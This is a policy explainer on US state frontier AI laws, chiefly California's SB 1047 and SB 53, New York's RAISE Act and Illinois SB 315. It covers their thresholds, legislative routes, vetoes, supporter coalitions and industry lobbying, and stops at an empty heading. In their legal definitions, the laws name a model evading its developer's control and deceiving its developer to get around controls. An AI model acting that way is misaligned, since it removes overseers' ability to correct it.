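# How state bills on frontier AI win support, get amended and survive a governor's veto

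## What state frontier AI bills do and what has happened to them

State frontier AI bills are proposed US state laws that regulate the few companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models. They address very large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or running a cyberattack on its own. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one such bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. A Utah bill, HB 286, died in the legislature in 2026. In Massachusetts, negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a Senate proposal in late November 2026.

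The three enacted laws rely mainly on disclosure. They require developers to publish how they manage the worst risks of their models and to report serious incidents to the state. The California and Illinois laws also forbid developers from punishing employees who raise concerns.

### Why states are acting

A US state may regulate business within its borders until Congress preempts, or displaces, its rules. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 4 December 2026, and governors have cited that gap when signing AI bills. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, called the law particularly important because the federal government had failed to act. WTOP reported that Illinois governor JB Pritzker, at the signing of SB 315, blamed the inaction of Congress and the president on special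 interests that profit from an unregulated industry.

These are politicians' accounts of their own motives, and members of Congress have at least been drafting bills. The National Law Review (2026), a legal news site, lists two that were introduced on 23 July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would set a uniform national standard, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their models down. President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI at all, but Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that some were doing so six months later.

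Laws in a few states can also reach most of the industry. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois hold about 20% of the US population but about 40% of the country's AI market, according to WTOP. A developer falls under these states' laws if users there can access its models, even if it has no office there, according to Mondaq (2026), which publishes law-firm briefings. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, since no developer is likely to build a separate model for Illinois.

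### What makes a bill a frontier bill

Frontier bills are a small share of state AI bills. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counted 1,093 AI-related bills across the 50 states in the 2025 sessions. Many AI bills concern everyday uses. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or a place in school, and binds both the businesses that make these systems and those that use them. Other bills target faked images of real people, or chatbots that pose as companions.

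A single bill sometimes covers several of these categories. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* describes a bill that covers those three subjects and several more. Frontier provisions are still recognisable in such a bill because they combine a computing-power threshold, a definition of catastrophe and usually a revenue threshold.

**Computing power.** In the California, New York and Illinois laws, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This is a total count of operations, not a speed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Legislators use computing power as a stand-in for capability. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*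 (2025), staff explained that the most advanced models at any time have generally needed the most computation. The European Union's AI Act sets a comparable threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high. It presumes that general-purpose models above that threshold pose systemic risk and puts extra duties on their developers, while its basic rules for general-purpose models also cover smaller ones.

**Revenue.** The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still report incidents and publish a basic report on each release, but it doesn't have to publish a full safety framework, which sets out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the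 revenue threshold at $100 million, and the committee staff list the increase among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

The National Law Review estimates that "only a handful" of companies are covered, and no state has published an official count. A press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced both SB 1047 and SB 53, names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had already made voluntary safety commitments. Those four are a fair guess at the core of the group, though the list is not a legal finding. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but the number of companies should grow more slowly because one company can train many models. A firmer count may come from Illinois, where the General Assembly has ordered the state's emergency management agency to publish a list of the large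 developers that file disclosure statements.

**Catastrophic risk.** The Illinois definition, which follows California's almost word for word, has several parts, and a danger must meet all of them:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, would materially contribute to the harm.
- A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.
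- The model would do one of a few listed things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

Legislators also excluded information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activities of the federal government and falls in a company's share value. (WTOP's story gives the damage figure as $1 million, but the correct figure is $1 billion.) Most familiar complaints about AI fall outside these laws because they do not meet this test, though they may be grave. Examples include a hiring tool that discriminates, a faked video of a candidate and a chatbot that encourages one person's suicide. Earlier bill text from the Massachusetts Legislature uses the same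 50-person threshold.

A related term, "critical safety incident", defines what a developer must report to the state. California and Illinois list four kinds. The first is theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control over a model that results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind can require a report before anyone is hurt.

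### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stop

SB 53 took the ordinary route, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of every action on the bill, allows a reader to follow it stop by stop. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. In California the legislator who carries a bill is its author, while a sponsor is an outside group that proposes and promotes it. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. (In Illinois, confusingly, the sponsor is the legislator.)

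Two Senate policy committees held hearings on SB 53 in the spring, and each approved it 13–0. The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which looks at what a bill would cost the state. On 21 April, that committee put SB 53 on its suspense file, a holding list for bills with a significant cost. The committee works through the list in one sitting, with little or no debate on individual bills. A bill left on the list dies without anyone having to speak against it. SB 53 came off the list on 23 May, with amendments, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 five days later.

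The Assembly, California's lower chamber, put the bill through the same steps, including another stay on a suspense file in August. Amendments on 5 September sent the bill back to committee for one more hearing, and the Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September. The Senate then had to vote on the Assembly's changes, a step called concurrence, and accepted them 29–8 the next day. Newsom received the bill on 23 September and signed it on 29 September.

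Senate support for the bill had slipped from 37–0 to 29–8, even though the amendments between the two votes had mostly narrowed it. Support for SB 1047 also slipped, from 32–1 in May 2024 to 30–9 in August, after Wiener had amended it in response to industry advice. Roll calls don't record why senators voted as they did. Plausibly, senators risk little by supporting a bill in the first floor vote, because everyone expects the other chamber to rewrite it, and opponents save their effort for the last vote.

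When the two chambers cannot agree on one text, a few members from each negotiate a compromise in a conference committee, and both chambers then vote on it. LegiPlex (2026), a legislative tracker, shows this process in an unrelated Massachusetts bill. The Senate replaced the House's text with its own, the House rejected it and named three negotiators, and the Senate insisted on its version and named three of its own. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that the Massachusetts frontier proposal has also reached this stage. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) shows that the frontier chapter is section 106 of a wide-ranging economic development bill that also covers matters such as liquor licences. Negotiators could drop that section, and legislators would then vote on the rest of the package without ever having to vote against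 AI safety.

Bills also stall earlier and with less notice, but an inactive bill is weak evidence that its proposal has died. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen first filed her AI Safety Measures Act on 3 February 2026 as SB 3312. FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists committee assignments and two deadlines for the bill, but no vote. The proposal then moved to SB 315, which had begun in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315) including organisational requirement* (2026), and had sat idle for 13 months. On 11 May 2026 Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its entire text. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed the new version on 21 May and the House passed it on 27 May, 16 days after she filed the amendment.

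Leaders or authors can also decline to call a bill for a floor vote. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan did this in 2024 with a bill on automated decisions, not frontier AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee had narrowed it to employment, and she told Pluribus News that she had the votes but preferred to hold the bill and get the policy right. The Connecticut House declined to take up an AI bill in 2025.

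### Veto and override

A veto is a governor's refusal to approve a bill, which sends it back to the legislature with objections. Legislators can still enact the bill by voting to override the veto, which usually takes a supermajority. California requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047 had won 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, six too few for an override. Newsom objected mainly that the bill sorted models by size and cost rather than by how people use them. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed, with the Senate's consideration of the veto still pending. California legislators had not overridden any governor in more than four decades.

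SB 53 passed both chambers with the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto, and Illinois SB 315 far exceeded that state's three-fifths requirement. These margins don't guarantee an override, because members who vote for a bill may not vote for it again over a governor's objection, particularly when the governor belongs to their own party, as in all three states that have enacted frontier laws. Most of the bargaining therefore happens before the governor decides whether to sign. In New York, this regularly takes the form of chapter amendments, which are changes that the governor negotiates before signing and the legislature passes afterwards as a separate bill.

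### The bills and their votes

The vote counts below for SB 53 and SB 315 come from LegiScan, and those for SB 1047 come from the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. Two of the California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, differ from the others because, as introduced, they dealt with the outside bodies that would check AI developers or systems. SB 813 covered private organisations that could certify developers, and AB 1405 covered a public register of AI auditors.

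| Bill | State | Author | Floor votes | Outcome and date | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Sen. Scott Wiener | Senate 32–1; Assembly 48–16; Senate concurrence 30–9 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never in force; audits would have begun 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 | California | Sen. Scott Wiener | Senate 37–0; Assembly 59–7; Senate concurrence 29–8 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
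| RAISE Act | New York | Sen. Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores | Passed both chambers | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| HB 286 | Utah | Rep. Doug Fiefia | No final passage | Died in 2026 | None |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen | Senate 52–5; House 110–0 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| SB 813 | California | Sen. Jerry McNerney | Not given | Introduced February 2025 | Not given |
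| AB 1405 | California | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Not given | Introduced February 2025 | Not given |
| Section 106 of S.3178 | Massachusetts | Senate Ways and Means Committee; Sen. Barry Finegold a leading advocate | Passed the Senate | In conference committee, late November 2026 | Not settled |

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for the safety framework and the annual third-party audit, which are required from 1 January 2028. Large developers must have a disclosure statement on file from 1 January 2027. The remaining duties have no date of their own, so they begin with the Act. They include publishing a report with each new model and reporting incidents within 72 hours. Some published accounts give different dates. WTOP's story has the whole law taking effect on 1 January 2028, and the National Law Review's chart puts transparency reports, incident reports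 and whistleblower protections in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same years as the statute for the law (2027) and audits (2028), though it dates the signing to 7 July where most accounts have the 6th.

From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their safety frameworks, a year before it requires them to have a framework. This probably matters little in practice, because SB 53 uses the same two thresholds and has required a published framework since January 2026.

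## Supporters: safety groups, labour unions and civil society

California is the easiest state in which to see who backs frontier AI bills, because committee staff list every organisation that registers a position. Staff listed 39 supporters of SB 1047 in mid-2024, and only 11 of them appear on the lists for SB 53 in September 2025. New supporters included more AI safety and AI policy groups, along with parents' and youth groups, technology watchdogs and two labour organisations.

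### The sponsors

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode Justice, now usually called Encode, is a youth movement for "safe and equitable AI" (Fortune, 2024). Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, presented SB 1047 as a way to hold Big Tech accountable in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The third sponsor of SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which KQED described as the lobbying arm of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The Secure AI Project was the third sponsor of SB 53.

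The sponsors made different cases for SB 1047. In letters that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its analysis of the bill, the Action Fund warned of dangers to public safety and national security. Encode stressed that the bill would cover only models that did not yet publicly exist and would each cost at least $100 million to develop. Olle talked mainly about corporate power. A legislator worried about bioweapons and one who distrusts large technology companies could therefore both find a reason to vote yes, which is probably the main advantage of such a mixed group of sponsors.

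Sponsors also defend a bill clause by clause. In a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Secure AI Project matched the bill's safety frameworks, release reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections to four recommendations from the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto. Opponents could hardly dismiss that group's report as biased towards the bill, because Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had opposed SB 1047. Encode was also close to the final negotiations, or at least well informed about them. It said that the governor's office had helped shape the last amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

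The printed letters do not always reflect the latest amendments, though. In its letter, the Secure AI Project still praised SB 53 for letting the attorney general redefine which companies the bill covers, a power that legislators had removed on 5 September. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The lists are decent evidence that a group wanted a frontier bill, but they don't reliably show whether it accepted the final cuts.

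### Scientists and company employees

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, backed SB 1047. Their support helped counter the claim that catastrophic risk is science fiction. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, told KQED that many eminent scientists were taking these risks seriously. He added that people could support the bill without believing that an "AI-terminator" will wake up and kill everyone.

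Scientists also influenced what committee staff wrote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took its classification of risks in the SB 53 analysis from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led and nearly 100 experts from 30 countries helped to write. Staff quoted a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and cited the centre's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The centre's lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047 a year earlier. But staff also wrote that experts disagree considerably about the danger from rogue or deceptive AI, partly because there is little evidence.

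By the sponsors' count, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies also supported SB 1047. They had inside knowledge of how the companies work, which outside scientists lacked. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, so the employees' support also showed that not all staff shared their employers' views. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, backed it partly for its whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

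SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 would have. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors, such as an outside tester hired to probe a developer's model for dangerous behaviour. An engineer on an unrelated team who notices a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal acts. Newsom's expert group had pointed out that such law leaves a gap, since releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal.

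### Who stayed, who joined and who left

The table compares the mid-2024 committee list for SB 1047 with two lists for SB 53 from September 2025, one from each chamber. "Joined later" marks groups that endorsed SB 1047 after the committee list and before the veto, according to their own letters or the sponsors' count.

| Organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Sponsor | Sponsor |
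| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Not listed |
| Secure AI Project | Not listed | Sponsor |
| SEIU California (service employees) | Support | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Joined later | Support |
| Iron Workers | Joined later | Support |
| SAG-AFTRA (actors and broadcasters) | Joined later | Not listed |
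| UFCW (food and retail workers) | Joined later | Not listed |
| National Organization for Women | Joined later | Not listed |
| Latino Community Foundation | Support | Not listed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Support |
| University of California | Not listed | Support |

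A group's absence from the SB 53 lists doesn't mean it changed its mind, because SB 53 was narrower and less contested, and a group with limited staff may have seen no need to register. Many of the missing groups are small AI companies, investors and student clubs for AI safety research. Their support in 2024 helped show that people who build AI could accept that year's bill. By 2025, support from Anthropic, a frontier developer, served the same purpose.

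The families' groups are the more interesting change. Common Sense Media, Parents Together Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Parents Television and Media Council all registered support for SB 53, although the bill covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and does almost nothing about what children see on their phones. Their experience with social media probably explains their support. Other advocacy groups, including the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California, argued in a letter urging Newsom to sign that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged nearly two decades earlier, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*. A group that believes waiting for proof went badly with social media can support a frontier bill on those grounds without taking a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

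The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses also lists the California Democratic Party and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, as supporters. The University of California had a more direct interest, because SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which the consortium must place within the university if possible.

### Fame

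More than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians also supported SB 1047, including Pedro Pascal, Ava DuVernay and Shonda Rhimes. On 24 September 2024, five days before the veto, they published a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). They told Newsom they wanted to believe he would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. SAG-AFTRA and feminist groups sent their own letters, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

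There was some reason to think late pressure might work, because Newsom had told the newspaper that the outcome on a bill like this depends on how persuasive the last person on the call was. But some Democrats opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and the progressive congressman Ro Khanna. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) describes Elon Musk siding with unions and social justice groups, while Pelosi and Khanna sided with the Trump-supporting investor Marc Andreessen. Celebrity Democrats could not present the bill as a test of loyalty because the fight did not follow party lines. The letter won a lot of press coverage, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

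### Why unions join

Labour organisations supported frontier AI bills early, although the bills say little about jobs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted labour organisations among SB 1047's supporters in spring 2024. Unions bring large memberships, which safety groups lack. SEIU has nearly 2 million members nationwide, and SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000.

The text of the bills partly explains labour's support. Unions routinely seek protection against retaliation, and a special rule for AI companies sets a precedent that other industries would notice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that SB 53 would rewrite whistleblower law for a single industry. CalCompute offers labour more tangible benefits. The Speaker of the Assembly fills three of the 14 seats on its consortium with representatives of affected workers' organisations. The California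 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also notes that the consortium must recommend how the project can prioritise employing the current public-sector workforce. That matters to SEIU, which represents many public employees.

These gains are small and can't explain why actors signed. Alliances probably explain more. A union that wants its own AI bills passed has reason to build goodwill with the few legislators who handle AI. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, for example, chairs the committee that heard SB 53 and also carried AB 412, a SAG-AFTRA bill on the use of copyrighted works in training. None of the unions has described its support as a trade, so this is an inference from which unions and legislators work together.

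Supporters may also have acted out of conviction. Government Technology's coverage of the celebrity letter noted that Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People who already distrust AI companies need little persuading that someone should oversee them. In a statement quoted in the same coverage, Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked the industry to move as fast as it can "while being careful not to break anything".

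### What unions ask for themselves

The bills that unions write are about work and pay. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called AB 2602 a top legislative priority in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The bill restricts contracts in which a performer signs over a digital replica without a lawyer or a union. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 412 with the Creative Artists Agency and the National Association of Voice Actors, according to KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*. SAG-AFTRA said the bill would require AI developers to list the copyrighted works they trained on. That same year, the state labour federation sponsored SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill to stop employers from leaving decisions on firing and discipline to software alone.

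The record gives some support to the suspicion that a governor who signs one kind of AI bill feels free to refuse another. In September 2024 Newsom signed two digital-replica bills, with SAG-AFTRA's president beside him in the union's picture of the ceremony, and vetoed SB 1047 later that month. A year later he signed SB 53 and, two weeks after that, vetoed SB 7. But in October 2025 he also signed SB 683, on performers' likenesses, so performers and safety groups both had a bill signed that autumn. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reports the union's thanks.

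Cost to business fits these decisions better than a limit on how many bills the governor will sign. SB 7 would have covered employers of every kind, whereas SB 53 binds a handful of developers and mainly requires documents from them. SB 1047 would also have bound only a few companies, but it could have cost them far more. If this reading is right, a union gives up little by supporting a light frontier bill, but that support probably won't persuade the governor to sign a workplace bill. Unions may be limited more by staff time. SAG-AFTRA, for example, had its own bills to promote in 2025 and does not appear on either SB 53 list.

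### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Supporters of AI regulation disagree most deeply over which harms the law should address first. In their analysis of SB 53, committee staff listed deepfakes, bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and the displacement of workers as risks that had already had real-world effects. They described large-scale misuse and loss of human control, the only risks of the two groups that SB 53 addresses, as less established and still under scientific debate.

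People who work on discrimination or surveillance think that is backwards, and some also think the premise is faulty. House Science Committee Democrats made that case against SB 1047 in a letter to California's legislative leadership. They cited testimony by the linguist Emily Bender, which they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions, and a paper co-written by Deborah Raji, who studies accountability for deployed algorithms. Privacy groups were less hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy both took the position "support if amended" on SB 1047.

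Supporters answer with what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early may produce rules that prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act if AI capabilities improve suddenly. This is a good reason to have some law on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that such a law should come before one on hiring software. Frontier advocates rarely need to argue that it should, because a legislature can pass both. The two kinds of bill still compete for attention and political effort, though this competition is hard to measure. Oakland Privacy's move to full support in 2025 suggests that groups like it find a disclosure bill easier to accept.

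Other advocates accept the aim but find the enacted laws too weak. Before SB 53 reached Newsom, amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the California and New York laws as "the starting point, not the finish line" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

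The sponsors' own argument for SB 53 supports this complaint. The Secure AI Project assured senators that the bill asks for very little beyond what large developers already do voluntarily. The state still gains something, because developers can withdraw voluntary promises when competition gets fierce, and under SB 53 a large developer must keep a framework and can be fined for breaking it. The gain is limited, since the developer still writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons.

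### The charge about money

Critics say that this support comes from a few wealthy donors who fund many groups, rather than from a broad movement. Fortune reported in July 2024 that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, funds the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good and has focused heavily on existential risk from AI. Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of SB 1047's supporters with ties to effective altruism, some of them funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

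He had a point about the coalition that summer. In a rough sort by name, about a third of the 39 supporters on the mid-2024 list were AI safety groups and nearly half were small technology companies or investors. SEIU and the activist network Indivisible were among the few with a mass membership. The charge fits the later coalition less well. Safety groups made up between a quarter and a third of the roughly 54 organisations on the Assembly's SB 53 list. That list also included a public university and three labour bodies funded largely by members' dues.

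Calvin's remark that nobody has to believe in killer robots to support the bill answers an accusation about beliefs. The unions' independence is a stronger reply to the accusation about funding, but it is incomplete because a list of names doesn't show who gives grants to whom, and some of the newer privacy and parents' groups may share donors with the safety groups. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, registered its own support for SB 53. Donors' motives have no bearing on whether a developer should report a dangerous incident, and the opposing trade associations depend on money from companies with a stake in the result. Funding does matter when a legislator decides how much weight to give the length of the list, since several groups that depend on one donor don't provide several independent judgements.

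## AI companies, investors and trade associations: lobbying and election spending

A trade association's letter can mislead a legislator because it reads as the view of a whole industry, even though the companies that fund the association may want different things. Shaw Local reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for Illinois SB 315 in May 2026, while TechNet, an association of technology companies, complained to senators about the bill's audits.

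### Why "industry" is several interests

Developers that already run safety programmes under their own voluntary commitments, such as Google and OpenAI, have little reason to fear a disclosure law. A state law can even save them trouble. OpenAI told Illinois legislators it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms, and nearly the same text in three large states comes close to one. A developer without a safety programme must find people to test for catastrophic risks, write a framework and answer for breaking it, so it has good reason to want a weaker bill or none.

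The enacted laws put few duties on the typical company in a venture investor's portfolio, because most start-ups earn far less than $500 million a year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still fought New York's RAISE Act, perhaps because it expects later bills to lower the thresholds or wants to keep states from regulating AI at all. The firm helps to fund Leading the Future, a political network that campaigns for a single national framework.

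Start-ups have their own lobby, the American Innovators Network. Andreessen Horowitz supports the network, according to San Francisco Public Press, so legislators who listen to it are hearing from an investor as well as from founders. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, told Illinois legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, but the bill requires audits only of large developers. Kudon had a stronger point when he said that a small company that adapts someone else's large model might itself count as a frontier developer, since the line between building a model and adapting one isn't always clear. Such a company would still face only the bill's lighter duties, with no audit.

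Trade associations need positions that all their members can accept. This tends to favour whichever member objects most, because a member that likes a bill loses little when its association opposes it, while one that hates the bill may leave if the association doesn't oppose it. An association also lets a company fight a bill without doing so in its own name. A legislator who wants to know what a particular developer thinks therefore has to ask that developer.

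A company and the people who work there can support different sides. OpenAI testified for SB 315, and its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Current and former OpenAI employees have given money to Guardrails Alliance, a committee that two Democratic operatives founded to oppose Leading the Future.

### Positions on five bills

A dash in the table below means that the organisation's position has not been established. The organisation may still have expressed one, since companies often write to legislators privately or work through an association. "No public support" is a firmer finding, based on San Francisco Public Press's report that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly.

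| Organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tentative support after amendments (2024) | Support (2025) | — | Testified in support and sought amendments (May 2026) | Broke with its peers (2026) |
| OpenAI | Opposed (2024) | No public support (2025) | — | Testified in support (May 2026) | — |
| Google | — | No public support (2025) | — | — | — |
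| Meta | Opposed (2024) | No public support (2025) | — | — | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Co-founder Marc Andreessen opposed (2024) | — | Opposed (2025) | — | — |
| TechNet | — | — | — | Objected to audits (May 2026) | — |
| Chamber of Progress | — | — | — | — | — |
| American Innovators Network | — | — | Opposed (2025) | Objected to audits (May 2026) | — |
| Leading the Future | Did not yet exist | — | Supports the amended law (July 2026) | — | — |

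OpenAI's position changed the most, from opposing SB 1047 in 2024 to testifying for SB 315 less than two years later. The company may not have changed its mind, because the bills also changed. SB 1047 could have cost a developer far more, whereas the Illinois amendments state that SB 315 creates no civil liability. Anthropic also supported the bills more firmly as they became less burdensome. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes Anthropic as tentatively supporting an amended version of SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom. The company later endorsed SB 53.

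Leading the Future supports the RAISE Act as Governor Kathy Hochul had it amended, with weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto pointed to that support as proof that the network doesn't oppose all state laws, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). But the network spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly author, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

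### Lobbyists and requests for amendments

Companies that lobby on California bills must report their spending to the state. Anthropic reported spending $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, according to San Francisco Public Press. A company that supports a bill may still lobby for wording that suits its own practices, or to help the bill's author answer opponents. The $200,000 figure doesn't show what Anthropic's lobbyists asked for or whether they had more influence than others.

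The amount is also tiny compared with campaign spending. Leading the Future spent about 40 times as much against Bores alone. Lobbying can still be at least as effective, because a meeting costs almost nothing and a developer's staff know how models are tested and how incidents come to light, which few legislative staff do. Someone who can supply a workable definition has an advantage over someone who can only criticize one.

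Anthropic used that advantage openly in Illinois. It was one of four parties whose requests and recommendations contributed to the May 2026 amendments to SB 315, along with the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project and the Senate's Republicans. The amendments clarified who may carry out an audit and what it must cover, protected proprietary information, and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. They also required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, and added to what a safety framework must contain. Some of these changes make compliance easier and others make it harder, so Anthropic's influence can't be inferred from the amendments alone.

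The California record is thinner. It shows which clauses were cut from SB 53 and when, but not which company wanted each cut. Technology lobbyists told Senator Scott Wiener that they disliked early versions of the bill. Late amendments cut its fines and audits, relaxed its reporting duties and narrowed its whistleblower protections. This sequence is consistent with lobbying having caused the cuts. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener for documents on his contacts with industry, but he did not respond. Officials in the legislature refused to release any because the state's open-records law for legislators exempts their correspondence.

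Formal letters are a poor substitute for those documents because they can mislead about a bill's prospects. New York legislators received 79 letters on the original RAISE Act, and 73 supported it, including some from start-ups and venture capital firms, but the bill did not become law unchanged.

### Ads and text messages in New York

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul made her decision on it in December. In the last weeks before that decision, the American Innovators Network spent more than $100,000 on digital ads and also sent text messages to New Yorkers. In both, it warned that the bill would destroy jobs and stifle innovation. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, said that he and his colleagues had felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups had taken turns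 publishing material against the bill.

Polls put support for the bill among New Yorkers at 84%, and an ad campaign of this size could hardly have turned the public against it. But the campaign only had to influence the governor, who alone still had to decide and was raising money for her re-election from people on both sides of the dispute. Ads and texts show a governor that signing a bill will bring her trouble, even if most voters never notice them.

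The campaign's effect is hard to separate from other influences in the same direction. Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach, and Hochul could have wanted the two states' rules to match even without the ads. But she was also negotiating while Leading the Future was attacking one of the bill's two authors by name.

### The election committees

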